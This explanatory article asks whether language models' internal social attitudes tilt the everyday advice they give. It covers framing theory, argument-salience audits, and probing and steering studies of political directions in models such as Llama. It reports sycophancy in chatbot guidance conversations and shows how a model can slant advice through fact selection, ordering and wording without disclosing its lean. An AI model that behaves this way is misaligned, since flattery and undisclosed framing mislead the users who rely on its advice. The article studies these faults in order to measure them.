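# How language models' internal social attitudes shape the everyday advice they give

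## What the question asks, and the terms needed to answer it

Large language models are computer programs that learn statistical patterns from huge collections of text and use them to write new text. Companies turn them into chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. People ask these chatbots about code and homework, and also about their own lives, such as whether to take a job, what to feed a child or where to live. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports that 21% of British adults use chatbots for personal guidance, citing a poll of 2,000 people that the think tank Social Market Foundation released in October 2026. Many of these personal questions have no correct answer, and researchers have begun to ask whether attitudes that a model picked up in training bias its replies.

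A couple with a toddler can afford either a small flat in a walkable area or a suburban house with a yard, and they ask a chatbot which to choose.

A good answer needs several accurate facts, including how long the drive from the suburb to each parent's job takes at eight in the morning and how much the house costs a month, including a second car if the family would need one. It also needs the crash risk, which is harder to determine. That risk depends on how far the family would drive and on what roads, and living in the flat carries its own risk because cars also hit pedestrians. A chatbot may not have these figures and may give made-up ones, but the couple could in principle check them.

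The figures do not settle the choice, because somebody has to decide how much each of them matters. Space matters a lot to some families and little to others. "Independence" can mean having your own fence and front door, or a nine-year-old being able to walk to a friend's house without a lift. Some people enjoy the company of close neighbours, while others mostly notice the noise. Some people think of driving as freedom, some as a chore, and some as a harm to everyone else on the street. Several of these differences are also subjects of public dispute, which the couple's question touches on whether or not they meant it to. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from Reddit, where a user was deciding whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. When asked to name the main value behind each option, a language model gave "fulfillment" for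 the city and "stability" for the small town.

Suppose the flat saves the parents an hour of travel a day between them, and the house has two more rooms. Two advisers can agree on both figures and still disagree about the choice, because one would give up the rooms to save the hour and the other would not. If the couple have said that they hate driving, or that they want a second child, the adviser can use their weights. Otherwise, a recommendation needs weights from somewhere else. A chatbot can favour one option without stating its weights, just by which true facts it puts first, which is a form of framing.

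A *tilt* is a systematic lean in advice towards one option, beyond what the facts the user gave can explain. The lean must be systematic because chatbots vary their answers from one attempt to the next, so one reply in favour of the flat is only weak evidence of a tilt. A preference for flats across hundreds of couples in different circumstances, including many whose circumstances favour the house, would be much stronger evidence.

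### Inside the model

A language model splits text into short pieces and processes them in a series of stages called *layers*, often several dozen. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each piece, and these lists are its *activations*.

A list of several thousand numbers marks a point in a space with as many dimensions. A *direction* is a line through that space along which some concept varies. For example, text about crowded city streets might lie towards one end and text about farmland towards the other. If **a** is the list of activations and **v** is a direction of length one, the dot product **a·v** measures how far along the direction the activations lie.

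A *feature* is a direction, or a single unit in the network, that tracks a recognisable concept. Activations usually mix many concepts, so researchers separate them with a *sparse autoencoder*. This second, simpler network learns to rebuild each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Researchers don't choose the concepts in advance. People or other models label the entries afterwards by looking at the passages that activate them.

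A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression, typically a weighted sum of the activations, that predicts a concept the researcher has chosen beforehand. The researcher fits it to labelled examples and then tests it on new ones. *Steering* changes the activations while the model writes, to see whether the text changes. The researcher either replaces **a** with **a** + α**v**, where α sets the strength and sign of the push, or removes the part of **a** that lies along **v**. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used steering at graded strengths to make five versions of one chatbot, from warm and relationship-seeking to cold and formal.

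In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. *Post-training* is all the training after that, including learning from human feedback on its answers, and it turns the text predictor into an assistant. Attitudes could enter at either stage. According to earlier research cited by Chen and colleagues, training text can pass on social biases and cultural stereotypes, and human feedback may add the value judgements of the people who train the model.

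A *latent attitude* is a pattern in a model's activations that tracks one side of a contested social question, whether or not the model ever states that side. A *worldview feature* is an internal direction or unit that tracks a cluster of related attitudes, such as a preference for dense, walkable cities and the views on cars, yards and zoning that often go with it.

### Four claims in one complaint

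Someone who complains that a chatbot "is biased towards city living" may be making as many as four claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence: that the model represents a pro-city attitude, that this attitude affects its answer, that the model's output does not disclose this effect, and that the answer influences the user.

Representation is the easiest to show. A researcher fits a probe to activations from some prompts and tests whether it can identify which side of the question is involved in new prompts. It should do clearly better than guessing, and better than a method that only counts words associated with each side. But success would be unsurprising, because a model that can write convincing speeches for both a town planner and a suburban homebuilder must somehow represent the difference between them. The probe may also have detected something other than the model's own leaning,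 such as the attitude of the user or of a character in the text.

To show that the attitude affects the answer, a researcher has to intervene on it. The researcher keeps the couple's message fixed, steers the model along the direction in question and checks whether the recommendation shifts. A push of the same size in a random direction serves as a control, since any hard enough push can disturb a model's writing. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) show in *Advising or Convincing?* that a model can represent an attitude that barely affects its answer. When they told models to argue for an assigned side, a probe could still recover the side the model picks for itself, but steering against that side left the arguments almost unchanged. When a user wanted help thinking a question through, the same steering reversed the lean of replies in two of three models. Because a direction can affect one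 kind of answer and barely affect another, the evidence has to come from the kind of answer being studied.

An audit of only the finished answers also leaves a gap, because it can show that a model favours flats but not which internal pattern, if any, is responsible.

*Disclosure* means that the answer tells the user that the model has a view of its own, or that the view affected the advice. People or classifier models can check a large number of replies for such statements. "I tend to favour walkable places, so discount this accordingly" would count, but "It depends on your priorities" would not, because it refers only to the couple's values. Steering experiments don't test for disclosure, because an attitude can drive an answer that openly states it. Failing to disclose a view is a fault only if the model has one, so a model with no leaning about flats and houses conceals nothing by not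 mentioning one.

Studying the model alone cannot show whether its answer influences the couple. They may have wanted the flat all along, or they may ask a sister and a mortgage adviser and follow their advice instead. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by the company that makes Claude, found that people sought personal guidance in about 6% of a large sample of conversations, but its transcripts could not show whether Claude had changed anyone's mind. Finding that out requires comparing people who received tilted advice with similar people who did not, preferably assigned at random. Kirk and colleagues ran a trial of this form with their five chatbots, assigning 2,026 British adults to different versions for four weeks of short weekday conversations. They varied the chatbot's warmth, and a trial of social attitudes would have to vary the tilt in the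 same controlled way. It would also need to record what people went on to do, since someone can agree with advice without acting on it.

### Error, agreement and tailoring

Suppose the model tells the couple that the drive from the suburb takes 25 minutes when it takes 50. Its answer will lean towards the house because of a factual error, and that lean should disappear once the couple supply the right number, whereas a tilt would remain. Factual errors and tilts are harder to tell apart when the errors all favour the same option. If a model underestimates suburban drives but never underestimates walks, a tilt may be causing the errors.

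Agreeing with whatever the user says is a different fault, which researchers call sycophancy. Anthropic describes it as excessive agreement with a person's perspective where the assistant should have challenged it, and its automatic classifier found it in 9% of the guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. If a couple already prefer the flat, a sycophantic model and a model with a pro-city tilt may give them the same reply. Telling the two apart takes *matched prompts*, which are identical except for one detail. Here, the couple say they are leaning towards the flat in one version and towards the house in the other. A model that backs whichever home they prefer is following the user, while one that backs the flat both times, on evenly balanced facts, has a lean of its own. Many answers will show some of each, such as an enthusiastic case for the flat in one version and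 a lukewarm case for the house in the other, so it makes sense to measure the two influences separately instead of labelling each model as one type or the other.

In tailoring, the user has stated no preference and the model guesses one. If the couple mention a pickup truck, a cargo bike or their church, the model infers what sort of people they are and recommends what it predicts they will like. Matched prompts can test for this too, by swapping the truck for the bike and changing nothing else. Tailoring might produce no overall lean when averaged over many kinds of users, while still pushing each group towards what the model predicts it will like. Tailoring can also be mistaken for a tilt. If an auditor writes every test message in the style of a young professional and finds that the model always recommends the flat, the result may show only what the model recommends to young professionals.

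Some tailoring is good advice. If the couple say that one of them uses a wheelchair and the flat is up three flights of stairs, the model should take that into account. Tailoring becomes a problem when the model uses a group label to infer a preference the couple never expressed.

### What "position" means

Much of this research depends on knowing which side a model itself takes, but chatbots often decline to take one unless pressed. Researchers usually address this with a *forced choice*, a prompt that makes the model pick one of two sides. Pradhan and colleagues gave each model questions with two opposing one-sentence answers and told it that it had to choose. They asked each question six times, balancing the order of the answers, and treated the result as the model's position. The picks split evenly in 13 of the 1,320 pairings of a model with a question. In those cases, they counted the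 model as having no position and excluded the pairing.

They state explicitly that "position" means behaviour under a particular test, not a belief. Saying that a model believes toddlers are better off in cities would be a much stronger claim. It would imply, for example, that the view holds up when the question is reworded and fits with the rest of what the model says. The test does not address the dispute over whether language models have beliefs at all. A forced choice also makes a model pick one home when it might otherwise have said that both have their merits, and a single pick does not show whether the model leans strongly or hardly at all.

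The forced choice does provide a measurement that anyone can repeat. Researchers can use it to test whether the model's pick predicts which way its advice leans when a couple describe their own flat and their own house. It might not, because a model could pick city life six times out of six and still give the couple an even-handed answer.

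## How framing tilts advice without a false statement

A chatbot that always picks city life when researchers force it to choose could tilt its advice to the couple toward the city without saying anything false, just by choosing which facts to mention, how to word them and where to put them. Psychologists and communication scholars call this *framing*, though they use the word for two different things.

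### The same facts in different words

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between two programmes. With Program A, "200 people will be saved". Program B offered a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. A second group of 155 read the same story, but with the programmes described in terms of deaths. With Program C, "400 people will die". Program D carried a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would.

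Programs A and C have the same outcome, since saving 200 of 600 people leaves 400 dead, and B and D are the same gamble. Yet 72% of the first group chose the certain option, compared with 22% of the second. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Their explanation was that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point. Each further life saved seems to add a little less value than the one before, so saving 200 for certain looks better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600. Each further death also seems to add a little less harm, so 400 certain deaths look nearly as bad as 600, and a chance of avoiding them all seems worth the risk. Losses also weigh more than gains of the same size, so a difference between two options matters more to people when it is described as a drawback of one than as an advantage of the other.

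That last point applies to the couple. "The flat saves you an hour a day" and "you'd lose an hour a day with the house" describe the same difference, but the second will probably count more heavily against the house. Likewise, "you'd give up two rooms with the flat" will probably count more heavily against the flat than "the house gives you two more rooms". A chatbot that described the extra travel as a loss and the extra rooms as a gain would favour the flat in both sentences.

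Wording can also change how people judge the same benefit. Tversky and Kahneman mention an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that cut the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine less when told that it worked in half of all cases than when told that it worked fully against one of two equally likely strains.

### Different facts brought forward

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gave a broader account, drawing mostly on research into news. On this account, to frame is to select some aspects of a situation and make them more *salient*, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. Frames can define a problem, name its causes, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy. Entman's example is American news during the cold war, which treated civil wars abroad as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned their aggression as atheistic and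 recommended American support for the other side. A single sentence may do several of these things, and a frame need not do all four.

Advisers can frame the choice between the flat and the house in the same ways. One might define the couple's problem as finding enough room for a growing child, and another as keeping driving from taking up too much of the child's early years. If the parents say they are exhausted, the first might blame the cramped flat they rent now and the second their commute. Terms such as "a proper home" or "car-dependent" imply a judgement. Either adviser's recommendation may then seem to follow from the facts alone.

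Writers can make a point salient by placing it prominently, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol, such as a white picket fence. They can also leave out competing points, and Entman argues that omissions may guide an audience as much as inclusions do. In a 1991 survey he cites, a majority of the public supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Entman also warned that reporters can follow every rule of objective journalism and still convey one dominant frame, because scattering a few opposing facts through a story does not challenge its frame. A chatbot's obligatory "on the other hand" sentence could likewise leave the frame of its advice unchallenged.

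Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as we Know it*, distinguish the two traditions. *Equivalence framing* presents logically equivalent information in different words, as in the disease problem. *Emphasis framing* changes the content by emphasizing some considerations over others. In Druckman's (2001) example, people may judge a Ku Klux Klan rally differently depending on whether they hear about it as a matter of free speech or of public safety.

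Advice uses both kinds of framing, but mostly emphasis framing. Tversky and Kahneman could hold the facts constant because their problem contained only a few, and both groups saw all of them. Choosing a home involves dozens of considerations, including noise, stairs, schools, storage, grandparents and resale value. Whatever its own views, an adviser has to leave most of them out to keep the answer readable.

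### How well the theory holds up

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing. Frames had medium-sized effects on people's attitudes and emotions, but negligible effects on their behavior. The effects were also small in the more realistic experiments, where people encountered competing frames.

Two earlier studies help explain why competition between frames matters. In a 2004 chapter, Sniderman and Theriault showed some participants opposing frames side by side, and these people tended to choose the position that fitted principles they already held. In experiments published in 2007, on topics that included a proposal to limit urban growth, Chong and Druckman found that strong frames from opposite sides tended to offset each other, and that an argument's strength mattered more than how often people heard it. Strong convictions can protect people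 even from a one-sided frame. Entman expected that a firm supporter of civil liberties might reject mandatory AIDS testing even if a survey described it only as a health measure.

The couple may be either more or less susceptible to framing than these results suggest. If they consult only one chatbot, they hear no competing frame, which makes their situation more like the one-sided experiments. But they know much more about their own mornings and toddler than most survey respondents know about public policy. Experiments on political attitudes cannot show which of these factors matters more when people choose a home.

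Cacciatore and colleagues' more basic objection is that Entman's definition is "too loose to have practical value", because almost any difference between two messages would count as a difference in framing. Suppose one group reads that a child in the walkable area could visit friends alone, and another reads that a toddler in the suburb could play in the yard while a parent cooks. If the first group prefers the flat, the emphasis may have influenced their choice. But they may also have learned something they hadn't thought of, or the argument about friends may be the better one. Researchers couldn't tell from this experiment which explanation is right. Cacciatore and colleagues want researchers to drop the general label "framing", say which kind they mean and return to the narrower idea of equivalence.

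Their objection is a sound criticism of many experiments, but an experiment on advice could partly address it. Researchers could first give everyone the same full list of facts about both homes, then show each group a reply that differs only in the order of those facts and the space given to each. If the groups still differed, it would be hard to attribute the difference to new information.

The objection also affects what counts as a fault in an adviser. People ask for advice partly to learn what they have overlooked, so a chatbot that changes the couple's minds by mentioning the walk to a friend's house may have done its job well. The same could not be said of a chatbot that brought up children's independence with every family and never mentioned yards.

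### A choice that turns on weights

A small calculation shows the difference between informing the couple and changing how much each criterion counts in their choice. Suppose they score each home out of ten on space and on access, meaning how easily they can reach work, shops and friends. They then multiply each score by a weight for how much that criterion matters, and add the results.

| | Space | Access | Total with weights of 0.6 on space and 0.4 on access | Total with weights of 0.4 on space and 0.6 on access |
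|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 3 | 9 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| House | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 5.6 |

The house scores one point more than the flat with the first set of weights and one point less with the second, although no fact about either home has changed. If *w* is the weight on space, the flat scores 9 − 6*w* and the house scores 4 + 4*w*, and they tie at six points when *w* is 0.5. Moving a tenth of the weight from one criterion to the other changes the gap by one point, so a small shift in emphasis can decide a close choice.

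New information changes the scores instead of the weights. If the couple learn that a railway station is about to open near the house, they might raise the house's access score from 4 to 7. The house would then win by 7.4 to 6.6, even with the weights that favour access. In these terms, Cacciatore and colleagues object that a message can change scores and weights at once, and that an experimenter who sees only the final choice cannot tell which of them changed.

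A chatbot can shift the weights by how it divides up the criteria, even if its list looks like a helpful breakdown. If the couple give equal weight to every criterion in a reply, and the chatbot lists space once but splits access into the commute, the walk to the shops and the walk to nursery, access carries three-quarters of the weight. If the flat still scores 9 and the house 4 on each of those three, the flat wins by 7.5 to 5. If the chatbot instead lists access once and splits space into bedrooms, storage and a yard, with the scores again unchanged, the house wins by 7 to 4.5.

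The scores also involve judgment. The floor area of the house is a measurement, but giving it an 8 for space assumes that this family would use the extra rooms.

### Where a tilt can enter an answer

Suppose the chatbot sends the couple this reply, and every factual statement in it is correct:

> Both can be great choices! The flat gives the two of you back an hour a day, and you'd have shops, a playground and a nursery within a short walk. When your child is older, they could visit friends on their own. The house has two more rooms and a yard, but yards take work, you may need a second car, and some parents find the suburbs isolating. If space is a must, the house could make sense. Otherwise, I'd go for the flat.

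The chatbot compares only the two homes the couple asked about. A terraced house near a station might score 6 for space and 7 for access. It would beat both of the other homes at any weight on space between 0.4 and 0.6, so a couple who care about space and access roughly equally would do best to look for one. Leaving out the terraced house does not in itself favour the flat. But if the chatbot suggested such compromises to couples leaning towards a suburban house and never to couples leaning towards a flat, its advice would tilt against the suburbs, even if each suggestion was sensible.

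The chatbot describes the flat first, so the couple judge the house against it. It also gives five advantages of the flat, all to do with access (travel time, shops, the playground, the nursery and the child's later independence), but only two of the house, its rooms and its yard. It does not mention noise, stairs, monthly cost or whether the couple want a second child.

The last two sentences make the flat the default, so the couple need a special reason to choose the house. The chatbot could have written, "If you can't stand driving, the flat could make sense. Otherwise, I'd go for the house." That version fits the same facts but makes the house the default. For a couple with no strong feelings about space or driving, the default determines which home the chatbot recommends.

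All three caveats concern the house. The chatbot could easily have found some for the flat, such as carrying a pushchair upstairs, hearing the neighbours through the wall or running out of bedrooms. An auditor who checked each caveat for accuracy would find nothing wrong, because the problem is that none of them concern the flat. The wording also favours the flat. The chatbot says the flat "gives" the parents an hour "back", as if the hour had been theirs all along, but introduces the house's drawbacks with "keep in mind". Word choice can tilt the description of a street too, since "isolating" and "peaceful" might both be accurate.

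Only the closing recommendation states a preference outright. Without it, the reply would look neutral, but the order, criteria and caveats would still favour the flat. If people auditing advice or training a chatbot to be balanced tested only for explicit recommendations, the shortened reply would pass.

### Measuring emphasis in chatbot answers

Researchers have begun to measure several of these features on political questions. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) started from a published list of 243 short arguments for and against 28 proposals, such as abolishing capital punishment. They asked eight models a neutral question about each proposal, with word limits from 50 to 1,000 and also with no limit. Excluding a few refusals, they collected 6,645 answers. A ninth model recorded whether each answer asserted a listed argument, raised it only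 to rebut it, or left it out. Its labels matched those of two human annotators at least as well as the annotators' labels matched each other.

Limiting the length of answers shows which arguments a model keeps when space is short. Depending on the model, only 13% to 22% of the listed arguments appeared in at least half of its answers at each of the four shortest limits. Longer answers covered more, but even at 1,000 words no model asserted more than about 58% of the list. Models therefore normally select among arguments, and the question is whether their selection favours one side.

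Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan sorted the arguments along a social axis, from libertarian to authoritarian, and an economic one, from left to right. They scored each model on how often it asserted the arguments from each end, how well it kept them in short answers and how many words it gave them. All eight models leaned libertarian and left on all three measures. The list contained slightly more libertarian and left arguments, so a model that treated every argument alike would also have leaned slightly in those directions. Every result except Grok 4's economic lean in coverage was larger than this imbalance would produce.

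The order of arguments and the choice of which to rebut mostly favored the same positions. Answers opened with a libertarian argument 62.5% of the time on social topics and with a left-wing one 57.3% of the time on economic topics. Models sometimes rebutted the argument they opened with, doing so for 9.6% of authoritarian openings and 2.0% of libertarian ones. Individual answers can depart from this pattern. In one answer on capital punishment, Grok 4 raised arguments on both sides but dismissed those for abolition, an imbalance that counting the sides mentioned would have missed.

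This is good evidence that an answer can include both sides and still favour one. It is weaker evidence that the models treated the arguments unfairly, because the method assumes that every argument on the list deserves equal attention. Some arguments are better than others, and readers may want a model to spend more words on the better ones. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan say they measured emphasis, not whether the arguments were sound. The economic results also rest on only nine topics, and none of the questions came from people describing their own lives. The same method would still suit the couple's question. Researchers could list the main arguments for flats and for houses, collect answers to many couples in varied circumstances, and see which arguments remain when the answer has to be short.

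People also ask chatbots to summarise other people's writing, and the couple might paste in a page of residents' reviews of each neighbourhood. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) tested summaries of media interviews and Amazon product reviews. Most of the models changed the framing of the original in about 15% of cases, and the small model Phi-3-mini did so in 34.5%. These models, which included GPT-3.5-turbo, are much weaker than those people use in late 2026, so the rates may no longer hold. All the models tended to play down praise in the product reviews. A social attitude is an unlikely cause, as a general habit of toning down enthusiasm would be enough to produce this effect. Such a habit could also put the better-reviewed neighbourhood at a disadvantage, whether it was in the city or the suburbs.

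## Finding social attitudes inside a model

Researchers look for attitudes in a model's activations to find out what might produce a tilt. They mostly study party politics, because political scientists have already scored many politicians from left to right, which gives a probe something reliable to predict. They also mostly study small models, because a probe needs access to activations, which the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude do not give outsiders.

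### Predicting how lawmakers vote

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, used data on 552 American politicians, made up of the president and everyone who served in the Congress of 2019 to 2021. Each has a DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from voting records, on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Politicians who often vote together get similar scores.

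Kim and colleagues asked three chat models from 2023, Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, to write a statement by each politician. They supplied the opening words, "In 2019, [name] said that", and recorded the activations just before the model continued the sentence. These models are far smaller and weaker than the chatbots of late 2026.

They fitted a separate probe to each of a model's *attention heads*. An attention head is a part of a layer that gathers information from earlier in the text, and each head produces its own short list of numbers. Llama 2 has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it needed 1,024 probes. For one head, let **x**ᵢ be the list of numbers for politician *i*, and let *y*ᵢ be that politician's score. The probe predicts the score as a weighted sum, **θ·x**ᵢ. The researchers choose the weights **θ** that make this quantity as small as possible:

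Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − **θ·x**ᵢ)² + λ‖**θ**‖²

The sum on the left adds up the squared errors. The term on the right is a penalty that grows with the size of the weights, and λ, which Kim and colleagues set to 1, controls its strength. Without the penalty, each probe could easily have fitted chance patterns, because it had more than a hundred weights and only 276 politicians to learn from. Statisticians call this method ridge regression.

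Kim and colleagues fitted the probes on half of the politicians, predicted the scores of the other half, and then swapped the halves. They measured success with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order matches the true order exactly and about 0 when the two are unrelated.

| Model | Lawmakers, best single head | Lawmakers, average of 32 heads | News outlets, average of 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
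| Llama 2 | 0.854 | 0.870 | 0.798 |
| Mistral | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.764 |
| Vicuna | 0.861 | 0.885 | 0.720 |

Most of the successful heads were in the middle layers. Probes that could also fit curves did little better than linear ones in Llama 2 and Vicuna and slightly worse in Mistral, which supports the idea that ideology varies along a direction. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15, so the probes had not just found patterns in noise.

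Much of this success could come from identifying each politician's party. Suppose two parties of equal size do not overlap on the scale, which is roughly true of this Congress. A probe that separated the parties perfectly but ordered the members of each at random would reach a correlation of 0.75. The higher figures suggest that the probes also detected some differences within the parties.

Kim and colleagues ran a harder test on news outlets, using probes they had trained only on lawmakers. They had the models write as 400 American outlets, such as Fox News, and compared the probes' predictions with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company whose politically mixed panels score articles for slant. The predictions correlated with the ratings, so the probes must have captured something that politicians and news outlets have in common. That might be reputation, since the models' training text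 would have described both as liberal or conservative.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects what a model writes. They added a multiple of **θ** to the activations of the most predictive heads while the models wrote short statements on nine issues, including abortion, immigration and climate change. GPT-4o rated the slant of the 1,134 statements, and its ratings agreed closely with those of ten human raters. The further the researchers shifted the activations towards the conservative end, the more conservative the statements became. When they altered at least 64 heads, the correlation between shift and slant was 0.61 in Llama 2, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. Very large shifts made the text incoherent.

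The direction can therefore affect political writing, at least when the prompt calls for an opinion. Each statement began "Regarding [issue], I believe that", which is very different from a couple's question about a flat and a house.

Other researchers have since found similar directions in newer models. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a probe accuracy of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 8B (2024). In the same paper, steering along political directions also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, which suggests that they do not depend only on English vocabulary.

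### What is in a name

When a prompt contains little except a politician's name, it is unclear what the probe is detecting. In *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 and found correlations between 0.83 and 0.88. Nourji then asked the models to spell the same names backwards, a task unrelated to politics. Probes fitted to those activations still reached correlations of 0.68 to 0.77, about what party membership alone could produce.

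The models had evidently learned to associate the names with parties or reputations, and those associations were present even when the task did not call for them. A probe for attitudes to city living could rely on names in the same way. If it were trained on statements by well-known planners and well-known defenders of the suburbs, it might learn to identify the speakers rather than their views on housing.

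Nourji also repeated the analysis for 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004. The best correlations were 0.67 in Llama 3.1, 0.46 in Qwen and 0.42 in Llama 2. Correlations for American politicians from the same years were still 0.80 to 0.87, so the age of the data does not explain the drop. Nourji suggests that European members appear less often in English training text, and that the European left and right may not correspond to American liberals and conservatives.

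The attention heads that best predicted American ideology were largely the same ones that best predicted European ideology, with correlations between the two rankings of 0.85 to 0.92. The rankings from the spelling task matched less well, at 0.48 to 0.62, so some of the pattern seems to go beyond recognising names. But a direction learned from American arguments about suburbs may be a poor guide to how a model represents the choice of whether to live in one for a couple in Lyon, where the suburbs, flats and politics are different.

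### Why one axis is not enough

"Left" and "right" each cover several attitudes that don't always go together. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of France's National Front, which is usually described as far right but has supported left-leaning economic policies. A probe that learns a single left-right axis from such material may mix these attitudes up.

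Hu and colleagues split the left-right political axis into four: equality versus markets in economics, global versus national in foreign affairs, liberty versus authority in civil matters, and progress versus tradition in society. They had GPT-4o write left-leaning and right-leaning statements about the events in 970 news headlines, then looked for corresponding directions inside eight open models with one to eight billion parameters.

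Researchers compared three ways of finding a direction in a model's activations that separates left-leaning from right-leaning statements. The simplest subtracts the average activations for right-leaning statements from the average for left-leaning ones. Another takes the differences in activations between paired statements and finds the line along which those differences vary most. The last fits a classifier to the labelled statements. It worked best, with an average accuracy of 0.92 to 0.96 depending on the model, compared with 0.64 to 0.92 for subtraction and 0.50 (chance) to 0.84 for the line of greatest variation. A probe may therefore fail because of the method used, even when the attitude is present in the model.

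In an early layer of Llama 3 8B, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing position, had a correlation of 0.85 with the direction for authority in civil matters, a right-wing one. The model's activations there barely distinguished the two, but by layer 28 the correlation had fallen to −0.17. Whether two attitudes look the same can therefore depend on which layer a researcher probes.

A probe for a single left-right axis did well on new statements from the same collection, but its accuracy dropped on statements from a political questionnaire and a media-bias quiz. The four separate probes remained accurate on these, which also makes it less likely that those probes relied on GPT-4o's stock phrases for "equality" and "market". GPT-4o wrote both sides of the training data from short definitions, but its phrases would have helped less with statements from other sources.

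The same mixing appears in models' written answers. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) found that prompts meant to move models along either the economic or the social axis tended to move them along both. If attitudes to tax and tradition are this closely linked, what looks like an attitude to suburbs could easily be general conservatism.

### Before and after post-training

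Chatbots often avoid taking political sides. One possible explanation is that post-training removes the attitudes models pick up from their training text. Tam (2026) tested this in *The Neutral Mask* using two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the base model from before post-training and the "Instruct" model from after it. Meta post-trained the Instruct model on example answers and on people's preferences between answers, without reinforcement learning.

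Tam first fitted probes to the Instruct model's activations as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Given a random Republican tweet and a random Democratic one, the best probe scored the Republican tweet higher 93.5% of the time. Tam then gave both versions of the model 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be", and measured how far the activations lay along the partisan direction.

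The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, with positive scores on the Republican side and a standard deviation of 0.24. The Instruct model's scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.39, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The base model continued a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the foundation's voice, while the Instruct model described the foundation from outside and listed its positions. The two models gave similar advice on how to cook a steak and had nearly the same score.

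Tam concludes that post-training compressed the partisan signal and disconnected it from the model's writing, but did not erase it. The partisan direction clearly exists in the Instruct model, where Tam found it. The comparison with the base model is less certain, because Tam did not fit a separate probe to that model and warns that its scores may not measure partisanship at all.

The compression may also be a general effect of post-training that has little to do with politics. Tam used a sparse autoencoder and found that the 84 sentences activated 706 different features in the base model but only 244 in the Instruct model. If post-training makes the model process prompts of all kinds more similarly, scores would be closer together along many directions. Measuring the spread along unrelated directions, such as one for sport or the weather, would show whether the compression is specific to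 partisanship.

Five of the autoencoder's features had recognisable political content, including attacks on President Biden and progressive advocacy. Some were active in the base model on a few prompts, but none was active in the Instruct model on any of the 84 prompts. When Tam strengthened two of the features, the base model's political text became more partisan, while the Instruct model's stayed balanced.

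Tam describes the link between these features and the Instruct model's writing as severed, but the evidence doesn't establish that. The strongest pushes along the two features moved the partisan score by less than 1.5, while an equivalent push along the full partisan direction moved it by 12. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), Tam's earlier study, identified that direction and found that pushing along all of it changed the Instruct model's text and sometimes reversed its stance. A weakened link would explain both results.

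### When the missing concept is the problem

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found almost the opposite pattern with race. In explicit prompts, they asked Llama 3 70B whether it agreed that "black" is related to, say, "revolver". In implicit prompts, they asked it to match the words "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". Post-training cut biased answers to explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%, but raised biased answers to implicit prompts, where random matching would give 50%, from 64.1% to 91.4%.

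To see why, Sun and colleagues studied the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied its activations for "black" and "white" from the word-matching prompts into a new prompt that asked whether a blanked-out word referred to race or colour. The base model's activations suggested the two meanings about equally, while the post-trained model's pointed to colour. They infer that the post-trained model's safeguards against racial stereotypes were not triggered because it had not represented the words as racial.

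Their intervention supports this explanation. Replacing the activations with ones from a prompt that was clearly about race lowered the rate of biased matches from 97.3% to 71.2%, and further training that linked the words to race lowered it to 42.4%. The meaning of the matches is somewhat uncertain, since a model that reads "black" as a colour may be repeating old associations between darkness and danger. Sun and colleagues count any match as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial.

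In Tam's study, post-training left an attitude in place but mostly kept it out of the text, whereas in this one it made a concept less active and the output became more stereotyped. So an auditor who probes a model for an attitude to suburbs and finds nothing cannot conclude that its housing advice is fair. The model might, for example, treat "a yard" only as a maintenance task and never represent it as something families value differently. Any training to be balanced on contested topics might then not apply.

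### What a successful probe leaves open

Even a very accurate probe may have found information that the model does not use. *GenAI Models Capture Urban Science but Oversimplify Complexity* (2025) fitted a probe for a city's population and then edited the activations along the probe's direction, but the model's answers did not change consistently. Replacing a fuller set of activations did change them. Personality may work similarly. According to *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), Frising and Balcells found that directions for the "Big Five" personality traits worked well as probes but less well for steering.

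A probe may also have learned something that merely accompanies the attitude. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines whether models follow the developer or the user when their instructions conflict. Without using the models' activations, a classifier predicted the outcome with an accuracy of 0.80 from only facts about the prompt, such as the type of instruction. A probe with an accuracy of 0.82 on the same data would have added almost nothing.

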